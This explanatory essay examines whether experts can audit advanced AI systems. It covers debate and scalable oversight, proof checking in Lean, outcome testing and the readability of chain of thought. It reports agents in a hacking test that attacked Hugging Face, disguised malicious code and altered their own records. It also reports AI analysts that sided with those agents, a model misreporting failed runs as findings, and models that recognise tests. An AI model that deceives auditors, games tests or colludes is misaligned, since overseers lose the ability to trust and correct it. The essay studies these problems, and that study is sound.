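Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving disagree about whether people can solve this problem. Yudkowsky is among the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI. Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence, and previously held the same post at AISI. They debated at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, where they began by stating beliefs and raising a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), a record of the debate, opens with Yudkowsky's view that aligning superhuman systems is beyond current human institutions or any much like them, to which Irving signalled high disagreement.

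They then argued about scalable oversight, the use of AI to help supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Yudkowsky had earlier asked optimists online how anyone could justifiably trust an AI to give honest, good advice about alignment. He wanted a simple principle, not a large diagram too complicated for anyone to spot the mistake. He worried that if people can't tell good advice from bad, training a model on their ratings will teach it to give advice they rate highly, whether or not it is good. Giving the raters an AI assistant doesn't obviously help, because they also have to rate the assistant.

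Irving answers that this is a research problem with many possible solutions, some of which may work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he says the leading companies are training models to have good character, having models help to supervise themselves as they get stronger, and watching them closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this combination could work, though he calls it "very dicey". He would use mathematical models and small experiments to find where each method fails, and then find versions that avoid those failures. Developers could then choose their methods using some evidence about superintelligence, instead of extrapolating from systems at or below human level.

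Asked when developers should slow down, Irving answered "Now." He says that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work, and that none of the methods in use definitely work at scale. He explains the difficulty with a thought experiment in which people send a perfect superintelligence back in time to supervise the training of its predecessors, and all goes well. In reality, earlier and weaker models have to guide later ones, and he says we don't know whether that works.

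One of his examples shows how a weaker judge can go wrong even with help. In a method called debate, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do. This is meant to make honesty the winning strategy, because each debater can expose the other's mistakes. Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired at OpenAI, tested the method with human debaters arguing about physics problems. She fixed several weaknesses in the rules but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only insist that something was wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out.

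Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, and Irving says there is still no good solution. They are a problem for Leike's case too, because he relies on an assistant finding one mistake in work that has to be right throughout, and the assistant can't find the mistake in an obfuscated argument.

More recent experiments give Irving's side some support. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate on code and logic problems. Debate improved on their baselines once the judge was above a certain level of capability, so it can sometimes help a weaker judge. But one of the successful pairs was Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, neighbouring versions of the same model, and an auditor might face a much larger gap. Irving also says that current models can manage only a few turns of debate before their accuracy collapses, while people can debate for hours. Success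 with today's debaters may therefore be weak evidence about models that could debate for longer.

### How far the dilemma holds

The main reply to the dilemma is that trust comes in degrees. Patients rely on blood tests whose workings neither they nor their doctors can observe, because a test looks for one thing, has nothing to gain from the result, and has an error rate known from trials. An auditing tool could have all three advantages even if it were less capable than the target.

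Giving the tool a narrow task weakens the premise that a stronger target can outmatch it. A tool that only has to find every use of a stolen password doesn't need to understand everything the target was doing. The auditor can also check more of the tool's output, since each claim comes with a place to look. Some early evidence suggests that this helps. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, asked models to distinguish real research code from subtly sabotaged versions. Debate improved little, if at all, on a single judge model. A swarm of agents that each investigated one well-defined kind of sabotage did better, by about 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That difference could be due to chance, so the approach is promising but unproven.

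An equally capable tool gives less reason to doubt its motives if it has no stake in the result, but the other doubts remain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score, and an analyst reading about them afterwards has no such score to win. Yet the analysts that accepted the board's approval had nothing obvious to gain, and a model that has learned to make its work look successful will do so on any task it gets.

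The tool's record is the strongest part of the reply because it gives the auditor a reason for trust that doesn't depend on the tool's own claims. If the tool catches 90 of 100 planted flaws, she can take its miss rate into account, much as a doctor does with a blood test, instead of trusting it blindly or ignoring it. This also ends the regress if the planted flaws resemble the real ones and models from different developers don't all miss the same things.

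All of this is much less reassuring if the tool might deceive the auditor. A deceptive tool could do well on the planted cases and then lie about the one that mattered. She could still check the problems it reported, but she would have reason to doubt it when it reported none, and it could mislead her by leaving things out.

How much an auditor learns when an AI tool clears a target depends on whether the tool would cover for it. Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that the target is hiding a harmful goal, and *m* the tool's miss rate for such goals. If the tool never raises a false alarm, the chance that a cleared target has the goal is *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*). With *p* at 10% and an honest tool that misses one goal in ten, a clearance reduces the chance to about 1%. If the tool is instead a copy of the target that shares any harmful goal and would always cover for it, *m* is 100%,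 and the chance stays at 10% because the tool would clear the target either way. If the tool is a different model that has a 50% chance of covering for a target that has the goal, and is otherwise as skilled as the honest tool, the chance falls only to about 6%.

The auditor can't learn the right value of *m* from the planted cases if the tool can identify them. She could mix them with the real transcripts, so that a tool that deliberately misreported the real ones would risk getting a planted one wrong. But the tool might still tell them apart. Anthropic has found signs that Claude sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it.

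## The case for audits that people or simple programs can check

An auditor who can't rule out that her AI tool would hide the target's flaws can limit her audit to things she can check without it. She may be unable to judge whether a model's reasoning is sound or its aims are good, but she can measure whether it approves loans at equal rates across groups, check its proofs with a conventional program, and confirm whether its developer followed the release procedure. She can also refuse to clear any system whose reasoning people can't read. People who favour this approach accept narrower audits in return for results that don't depend on an AI model's judgement.

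### Counting outcomes

Suppose a bank decides loan applications with a system that nobody understands. It approves 1,200 of 2,000 applicants in one group (60%) and 1,080 of 2,000 in another (54%). To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor starts by supposing that both groups have the same underlying approval rate, which she estimates from all 4,000 applicants as 57%. The standard error of the gap, roughly the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce, is then

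√(0.57 × 0.43 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 0.0157,

or about 1.6 percentage points. Dividing the 6-point gap by the standard error gives a z score of about 3.8. If the underlying rates really were equal, a gap at least this large would turn up about once in 8,000 such audits.

The auditor does not need to know how the system works. A large volume of data is a problem for anyone reading transcripts, but it helps here. With 200 applicants in each group, the standard error would be about 5 points and the gap would be unremarkable, whereas with 20,000 in each, the standard error would be about half a point.

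But the auditor can't tell from the gap what caused it. Suppose the system approves 70% of homeowners and 50% of tenants, whichever group they belong to. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second own their homes, the groups' approval rates are 60% and 54%. The system could also produce the same rates by treating identical applicants differently because of their group. To distinguish these causes, the auditor can compare the two groups' approval rates among homeowners and among tenants separately. That takes no AI either, but she must have thought of home ownership and have data on it. An opaque system may rely on a combination of factors that nobody has thought to record.

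The z score also doesn't show whether the gap is acceptable. Even if home ownership explains all of it, somebody has to decide whether a lender may use home ownership when doing so disadvantages one group. US regulators have a rule of thumb for hiring: they generally suspect discrimination if the lower rate is less than four-fifths of the higher. Here the ratio is nine-tenths, so the gap would pass even though chance can hardly explain it. An AI tool wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about what counts as fair.

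Outcome testing suits loan decisions because they are common, recorded and easy to classify. It works badly for behaviour too rare to show up in a sample, and for harm that emerges only later, such as a security hole in a program. If a model might behave differently when it recognises a test, the auditor can count real decisions instead, much as the expert in the Austrian credit case asked for real scores. However, she then depends on the company to hand over complete records.

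### Proofs that nobody has to read

A proof checker can settle whether mathematical reasoning is valid, regardless of the author's skill or honesty. In Lean, for example, a person or an AI model can write a proof by any method. Lean then expands it into elementary steps, and a small part of the program, the kernel, checks that each step follows the rules of logic. According to the official manual, The Lean Language Reference, acceptance means that the theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and in the libraries it imports.

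The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is a good example of how much this can help someone who hasn't read the proof. It concerns polytopes, the many-dimensional relatives of polygons and cubes. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest path between its two most distant corners. Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most *n* − *d*, where *n* is the number of flat sides, or facets, and *d* is the number of dimensions. A cube has 6 facets, 3 dimensions, and a diameter of 3, so it meets this limit exactly. In 2010, Francisco Santos showed that the answer is no, with an example that exceeded the limit by 5%.

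Mathematicians then turned to a weaker version, which was that the diameter of a *d*-dimensional polytope with *n* facets never exceeds some fixed polynomial in *d* and *n* (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). This matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems that theorists traditionally picture as a walk from corner to corner of a polytope. If even the shortest walk can be enormously long, a method that worked this way could not always be fast. Kalai had led an open online collaboration on the conjecture in 2010. OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November 2026, and it passed Lean's proof check.

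Sophie Huiberts, a specialist in optimisation, had not looked at the proof when she wrote *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, but she believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. An AI model told her that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with ten billion billion digits. If that is right, nobody could build the polytope on a computer and measure it, so outcome testing would be useless. An expert with a proof checker such as Lean can still have excellent grounds for believing the result.

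### Whether the theorem is the one people meant

Huiberts's reasoning works if the theorem in the Lean file matches the conjecture, but the kernel can't confirm that it does. Xena illustrates the problem with two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean will still compile it, although nobody could prove it.

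A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous than a false one, because a proof checker will accept a proof of it. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warn of vacuous statements, whose conditions can never hold. For example, anyone can prove that every even prime above 2 is divisible by 7, since there are no such primes. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds that people can label a complicated statement "the Riemann hypothesis" when it is not.

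Lean users have a stricter tool, comparator, for checking proofs from people or AI models that might cheat. It compares the submission with a separately written challenge and allows only approved axioms. But the documentation on Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, describes a loophole in challenges that leave part of the answer blank. If the challenge is to supply a statement and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a submitter can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and pass every check without proving anything new.

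Gaps between what a paper claims and what its code proves are common even without cheating. Of the roughly 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper's title might assume it did.

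Somebody has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. For Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, that means reading around 5,600 lines. At ten seconds a line, one person would need two working days to read them, compared with 41 years for the whole proof. The reading would actually take longer because each definition needs careful thought, but the time saved is still huge, and it is the best argument for proof checkers. Yet in mid-November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most intricate definitions. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

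The Yang–Mills committee spent its time on this kind of reading, and accepted the existence proof after the submission had passed its own stronger tests. It had at first withheld OpenAI's material so that it could publish the proofs with an account of what they did and did not establish. That caused controversy, and on 25 November Douglas and colleagues released everything else they had, marking each item as unassessed. They plan to recruit more experts to help with the reviews. A computer can check the next proof as soon as it arrives, but people who know what the theorem should be will still need time to review it.

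### Bugs in the kernel

Lean's kernel is a program that people have to trust, and in July 2026 it accepted false theorems. On 25 July someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. According to Openwall (2026), a computer security site, both the kernel and Nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it. Three days later another user traced the result to a bug in the kernel.

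Lean's developers released a fix the same day. According to the notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, even with comparator. Nanoda didn't have that bug, but it had an unrelated one, and a single proof could exploit both. Running two checkers is therefore weaker protection than it seems if whoever writes the proof knows which two. A second checker still helps, because one kernel may reject a bad proof that another accepts. Lean Kernel Arena, a collection of tests for these programs, includes a test for a different bug that several versions of the official kernel failed and some independently built kernels passed.

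Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases because AI models are very good at exploiting kernel bugs. The models can also help people remove these bugs. According to the notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had to trust the model's judgement that the bug was real, since anyone could run the example and see Lean accept a false theorem.

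Somebody located the Collatz fault within three days, reduced it to a short example, and gave the developers something definite to repair. An auditor is in a much worse position when a judge model evaluates a transcript incorrectly, because researchers can retrain the model but can't usually point to the faulty line.

### How much of an audit can take this form

Lean is also a programming language, so people can use it to prove things about software. In slides from March 2026, de Moura describes how a general-purpose AI model translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The translation passed the library's tests, and the model then proved the code correct for every possible input. Compression suits this kind of proof because people can state exactly the requirement that decompressing a compressed file should return the original.

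Most of the claims that AI auditors test are much harder to define precisely. To prove that a chatbot can't help anyone build a weapon, an auditor would need a mathematical definition of help that covered every person who might ask. To prove that a model has no hidden aims, an auditor would need to define an aim in terms of the model's billions of learned numbers, and there is no agreed definition. The approval gap between two groups of borrowers is easy to define, but an auditor can check it with a calculator. Whether staff followed a release procedure depends on what they did, which a mathematical proof can't establish.

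The software around a model is a better candidate for proof. A developer could in principle prove that the program confining its agents never opens a connection to an address outside an approved list. The proof would hold no matter how clever the agents were, and an auditor could check it without reading anything the agents wrote. It would not protect against an employee putting the wrong address on the list, or a fault in hardware that the proof assumed was working. For the foreseeable future, proof checkers can support audits of some important parts of an AI system, but they can't replace tests of how the model behaves.

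### Auditing the developer

An auditor can also examine the company, using evidence that people have always been able to understand, such as minutes, approvals and interviews. Internal auditors have done this kind of work since the 1930s. They test whether an organisation's controls work, and they report to its board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider how internal audit might work at AI developers and compare three levels at which auditors could examine them.

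| Level | What auditors examine | How long the results stay useful | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities; whether filters block harmful answers | Shortest, because people keep finding ways round safeguards | High, because specialists are scarce |
| Surrounding systems | Access controls, logs, monitoring, response to incidents | Longer, because these change more slowly than models | Medium, because ordinary IT and security skills mostly carry over |
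| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, powers to override them | Longest, because these seldom change | Low, because the methods already exist |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they are plausible. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a careful audit of one model may soon describe a product the company has replaced. The company's procedure for approving releases might last through several models. Some dangers also lie outside the model. Thieves who copy a model's weights can retrain it to comply with dangerous requests, however well it refused them before.

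Much of this work needs no AI. To find out whether a monitoring system works, an auditor can arrange a harmless but forbidden action, such as an attempt to open a restricted file, and see whether anyone responds. She can do this without reading millions of log entries. To establish that nothing bad had already happened, however, she would have to read far more of the logs than the test requires, and would face the same problem as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

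Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that governance audits don't directly constrain the technology. Suppose an auditor confirms that the safety committee met before a launch, read the results of the dangerous-capability tests and had the power to delay. If the model recognised the tests and hid what it could do, the company still released a dangerous system even though everyone followed the procedure. A good process can make people more likely to ask for better evidence, but it can't produce evidence that nobody knows how to collect.

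An in-house team can see more than most outsiders, but it doesn't count as an independent auditor. Gomez and colleagues also consider outsourcing the audit function or combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists. The choice is already a practical one in Europe, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for providing assurance that they are managing the most serious risks adequately.

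### Keeping the reasoning readable

None of these methods gives an auditor much insight into what a model is trying to do. For now, she can often find out by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that most advanced models write out as they work. On a hard enough problem, the model needs these written steps to reach the answer. Chains of thought helped the Hugging Face investigators work out why the agents had acted as they did.

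Regulators or customers could require developers to keep models reasoning in text, storing memories as text, and communicating with one another in language that people understand. This is the most ambitious way to avoid relying on AI tools, because it would apply to claims about motives that an auditor can't test with a z score or a proof. It would also be the most demanding for developers, who may have to give up designs that work better.

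The fullest study of whether AI reasoning will stay readable is *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which the UK's AISI published in May. Drawing on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, charities and universities, it identifies more than twenty ways in which people could become less able to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems. It concludes that present methods rely on features of current models that are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes, and that no replacement is mature enough to compensate.

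Chain of thought is the most informative of these features and is already at risk. Taylor and colleagues consider designs in which a model would reason entirely in its internal state, leaving no text to read. Models might also store memories as lists of numbers, or keep changing their own weights after release, so that a system audited in March might behave differently by June. Models are getting better at recognising behavioural tests too, which already threatens the validity of some alignment audits.

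The fallbacks are weaker. One is to monitor only the model's actions. This is enough when a harmful action is obvious, but Taylor and colleagues call it a floor for oversight, insufficient on its own. They think training models to be more honest is promising but at an early stage. Developers have begun to use simple probes of a model's internals for some purposes, while more advanced techniques for looking inside models remain experimental. The use of simple probes is mildly encouraging for people who want to avoid AI judgement, because these probes don't need it.

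*Loss of Oversight* is a survey of informed opinion. It lists more than twenty possible routes to failure but does not measure a rate of decline. The experts disagreed about some of the most important routes, including whether hidden reasoning will take over. AISI's own summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, and Taylor personally describes current oversight as "pretty decent". However, the researchers rated likelihood and severity only for the period before AI systems fully automate AI research. They did not try to rate the danger from substantially superhuman systems, where the problem would probably be worse.

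A rule that reasoning must stay readable would also be hard to enforce, because a model can write fluent text that has little to do with how it reached its answer. An auditor can test for this without AI by changing or deleting some of the written steps and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need those steps. But this tests only one problem at a time, and developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. AISI warns that some of these properties could therefore be lost without anyone noticing.

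Even text that faithfully records the model's reasoning may be too long to read or too hard to follow, like the written version of the Riemann proof. Taylor and colleagues note that developers increasingly use AI systems to read other models' chains of thought. A readability rule wouldn't change that, but it would let a person read a passage that a monitor flagged and judge whether the monitor was right.

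## Whether experts without AI tools fall behind

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence so far on whether experts can manage without AI readers. On 26 August 2026, about six weeks after the attack, the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, published an unusually frank account of where their AI agents went wrong.

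Investigators had to reconstruct what about 1,200 AI agents had done over five days in July. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another during a hacking test, but the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on their message board. Many of the test's tasks were accidentally impossible. About 700 agents joined the attack, apparently hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

### How three people investigated 1,200 agents

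The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, they tested how much of the relevant activity these transcripts covered. They randomly sampled messages from the agents' board and had AI agents look for the transcript each came from. For 15 messages about the attack, the search found only three authors. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. Its larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

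Because of that result, the investigators got a third visit and a much better dataset of about 1,300 transcripts. This time their AI agents traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had posted them, and matched six more to a likely author. Sampling had shown that the evidence was incomplete, as it might in any audit. But the first AI search had also missed half of the authors it could have found, and the investigators learned this only because OpenAI repeated the work.

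The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, using free credits from OpenAI. One agent often directed a tree of others. For the final analysis, the investigators ran twelve sweeps of the transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to alert a human. In each sweep, the model read every transcript in stretches, listed the relevant entries, explained them, and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, went back to the transcripts when necessary, and wrote up its conclusions.

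The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Even at a low estimate of the transcripts' length, each page represented roughly a million words of them. The investigators said they didn't have time to read and use much of the output of three of the twelve sweeps, including the one on how the agents organised themselves into teams.

The investigators spot-checked what they could by reading many of the messages themselves, along with chunks of transcripts. The AI agents had picked most of these chunks, OpenAI's researchers had suggested some, and others were chosen at random. The investigators also questioned nine of the researchers in some depth.

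Some of the AI agents' work was easy to check. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so the agents helped write a program that estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. The investigators tested it by hiding times they knew and comparing them with the program's estimates. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions. The investigators could rely on the program for most purposes, and they knew it was weakest near the start and end of a transcript.

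They had no answer key for most of the other questions, such as whether an agent had meant to deceive anyone. To check such a claim, a person had to read and understand the passage, which was often difficult because the agents wrote to each other in a dense shorthand that meant little without context. In one message, an agent asked another to find a way to "bind" a "forge" to something, and METR says it does not know what this means.

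### How much three people could have read

Assuming each transcript was a million tokens long, three people reading eight hours a day could have finished fewer than three of the 1,300 in six days. Even a sample of 100 would have taken them about ten months.

A team of about 1,350 people could in principle have read everything in six days. At $50 an hour, their wages would have come to more than $3 million, about eight times the $400,000 that the AI analysis cost. But the investigators also needed to know how events in one transcript led to events in another, and they relied heavily on tracing each message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that read it. If 1,350 people had each read one transcript, somebody would still have had to work out how the events in them were connected.

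Ordinary software could have done more of the work than these figures suggest. OpenAI selected the last batch of transcripts with a text search for the message board's address. Simple pattern-matching rules also identified about 1.05 million of the board's 1.2 million entries as fragments of roughly 5,900 files. Without the files, around 63,000 messages remained. Three people could read those in about three weeks, at 20 seconds per message.

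An unaided team with a month might therefore have found out that the board existed, which agents used it most, and roughly when the discussion turned to Hugging Face. It would have had much more trouble explaining why the agents joined in, because their reasoning was in the transcripts. It might also have missed that agents had altered some of the records, which METR learned only on its third visit.

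### What went wrong with the AI analysis

METR expects that its report contains errors nobody has caught. Its AI agents made several mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. For example, an agent left a large amount of data out of an early version of one graph. An error like that is easy to fix once somebody sees it, but the graph may look reasonable without the missing data.

The AI analysts also tended to side with the agents they were studying, as with the stolen credentials. The attacking agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and labelled it temporary diagnostics. The second analyst cited the board's approval and suggested that, as far as the agent knew, the project's owner might have approved too.

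METR worries that this bias affected its own impressions. The investigators often relied on anecdotes that the AI agents had chosen and summarised, without reading enough of the transcript to confirm what had happened. They may therefore have judged the agents' motives too kindly. They may also have overestimated the agents' teamwork, which would have the opposite effect of making the agents seem more dangerous than they were.

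Finally, the investigators had no protection against deliberate deception by an AI analyst. They did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. METR also suggests that reading about agents that colluded might have made the AI analysts more likely to collude.

These weaknesses affect some conclusions more than others. The sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases. Closer inspection showed that only three to six were real, and no agent went through with it. People can check ten cases, but the claim that agents hardly ever thought of alerting anyone depends on the model having read 1,300 transcripts well. So does the conclusion that agents rarely tried to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks. METR attaches an explicit warning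 to this second conclusion because a deceptive analyst could have produced it.

Even the counts depend on how the model interpreted its instructions. In the final sweep, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other forms of cheating, were around 50%. Human readers would also have to decide what counts as an interest in tampering, but three people can settle on a definition by discussing examples. METR had to infer from the results that the model had read its instructions narrowly.

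### Faster than people, but worse at the work

METR concludes that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the same time without AI. It also believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors and written more useful reports that better conveyed how certain each claim was. The investigators kept adjusting their prompts, which helped somewhat, but they remain less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

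The two verdicts are compatible if the experts were behind only in how much they could read. They would rather have had a person read any given passage, but they used AI agents because there were far too many passages for people to read.

No human team analysed the same transcripts to test the second verdict, so it is the opinion of three experts who had spent six days correcting the agents' mistakes. "Enough time" could also mean years, and someone who spent that long reading 1,300 transcripts would get bored, forget things and change their mind about what mattered. The verdict is most convincing for short, self-contained pieces of analysis that most careful readers would get right, such as deciding whether a mislabelled piece of malicious code is deceptive.

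The investigators did have other grounds for it. METR's frontier risk report of May 2026 found that AI agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. It also found that they often broke the rules they had been given and acted deceptively on hard tasks. Models have improved since May, but the investigators had the same complaint in the Hugging Face analysis three months later, which used a newer model.

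### Deadlines, money and staff

The need for AI tools in this case depended on the deadline, and AI companies usually set the deadlines. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a new model before its release. They often share a single connection that limits how many queries they can send. A tester who reaches the limit on the second day of five can't run a thorough evaluation with or without AI tools, since AI agents that generate thousands of test conversations would reach it even sooner.

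Lawrence Chan, a researcher who used to evaluate models, told Axios that these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. If he is right, part of the auditors' disadvantage is unrelated to how capable the models are. A law that guaranteed testers two months and their own connection would reduce that disadvantage without any improvement in auditing tools.

More documents wouldn't necessarily help, though. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none (quoted by Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). He thinks auditors mainly need access to the people who built the system. The Hugging Face investigation partly supports him. OpenAI's researchers explained how the datasets were put together, which the investigators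 could not have learned from the transcripts. But the investigators still needed the transcripts to find out what the agents had done, because no employee had read them all.

Chiodo also believes that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody else can audit that role's work. Few organisations could assemble such a team. AI tools might fill some of the gaps, but nobody on the team would be qualified to check their work in those areas. For example, an auditor who knows computer security can tell when an agent has misread an attack, but may be unable to check the agent's assessment of how a company trained its model.

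### Whether experts can still judge the work

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, has produced some evidence on whether experts also lag in depth. It tried to hand its own work over to AI models and had its staff grade the results.

In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the work by the standards they apply to colleagues. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, in *We tried to automate Epoch*). If a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

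The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one failure, GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failed runs as a key finding about what the models could do. An auditing agent that made this mistake might report that a model was incapable of something dangerous when the test had cut off its output.

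Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, and none met the standard for employees on any task (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but when people graded their work by hand, Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher. An auditor who chose between them by their benchmark scores would have missed this large difference.

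Hong found that, on research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble picking out the key findings. The Hugging Face investigators used a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on different tasks and also found that its reports often failed to highlight what mattered most. This is a problem for auditors, who may never learn of an event that a summary leaves out.

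The models also rated their own output above better work by people. At least in this kind of research, then, people judged quality better than the models did, and an auditor with enough time would have no reason to use a model to decide which of two reports was better.

Experts' advantage may not last long. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average score rose from 65% to 82% in less than a month. Epoch had already dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on its first attempt. The Remote Labor Index, which covers freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, shows a similar trend. Human evaluators compare each AI submission with the work of a paid professional. By July 2026 the best model had done at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index began (Center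 for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Evaluators still preferred the professional's work on about five projects in six.

Neither test could have revealed a model that exceeded people in depth, because both consist of tasks that people already do well. A model that makes worse charts than a designer might still do mathematics that no one can follow. The tests do show that experts can still judge how well AI systems plan experiments, interpret data and write up results, and an audit consists largely of the same work.

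### Where more time would not be enough

For most of what auditors now examine, including transcripts of AI agents, logs, research reports and data analysis, experts without AI tools fall behind only in how much they can read. A person who reads a passage with enough context can usually tell what happened and whether the agent behaved badly, often better than the available tools can. The shorthand on the agents' message board was a harder case, but the same is probably true of it. It was obscure because it referred to thousands of other messages, and someone with time to read those could have worked out most of it.

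Mathematics is the clearest example of a field where AI reasoning may be too deep for experts without AI tools to follow, though much of the difficulty with the AI proofs may come from their length.

Computer security may be the next field where experts without AI tools fall behind. Many frontier models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder test in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

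Experts would still understand each flaw after buying it, so the testers are currently limited by money. But one leading AI company suggested to Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. The auditor would then depend on an AI system to create the test as well as grade it, and the test would involve attacking real software. More money would not solve the problem if models came to find flaws that human specialists could not understand even after an explanation.

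Models also don't always write down what influences them, a problem auditors can't solve with more time and expertise. In August 2026 the research lab Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who they think they are talking to. The researchers gave models the same tasks and changed only the user's identity. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned for longer with people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible with newer models.

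Transluce found the effect by running a controlled experiment. An unaided auditor can do the same, although scoring many answers for caution would take a lot of reading. This method works only if somebody first suspects that the user's identity matters. An interpretability tool might reveal an influence that nobody had thought to test for.

Researchers disagree about what to do in the meantime. Chiodo recommends studying how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed, because its behaviour in tests can't be trusted on its own. An auditor without AI tools could do this by reading a random sample of real conversations. Steinhardt isn't convinced, because past conversations can't reveal a new problem before it happens.

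## Whether checking is easier than producing

The case for AI-assisted auditing rests on the assumption that checking work takes less effort than producing it. For example, to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 10,403, a person can divide it by each prime in turn. The first 25 primes all fail, and then 101 goes in exactly 103 times. Someone who has the answer can confirm it with one multiplication.

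The difference in difficulty between checking a number's prime factors and finding them grows quickly with the size of the number. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can confirm the two factors in a split second, but it has practically no chance of finding them.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although people can quickly tell whether it works. Anyone can see whether the photos load, but clicking around won't show whether the site has a security hole. Whether checking is easier therefore depends on the particular question and the evidence that comes with the answer.

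### Questions whose answers are easy to check

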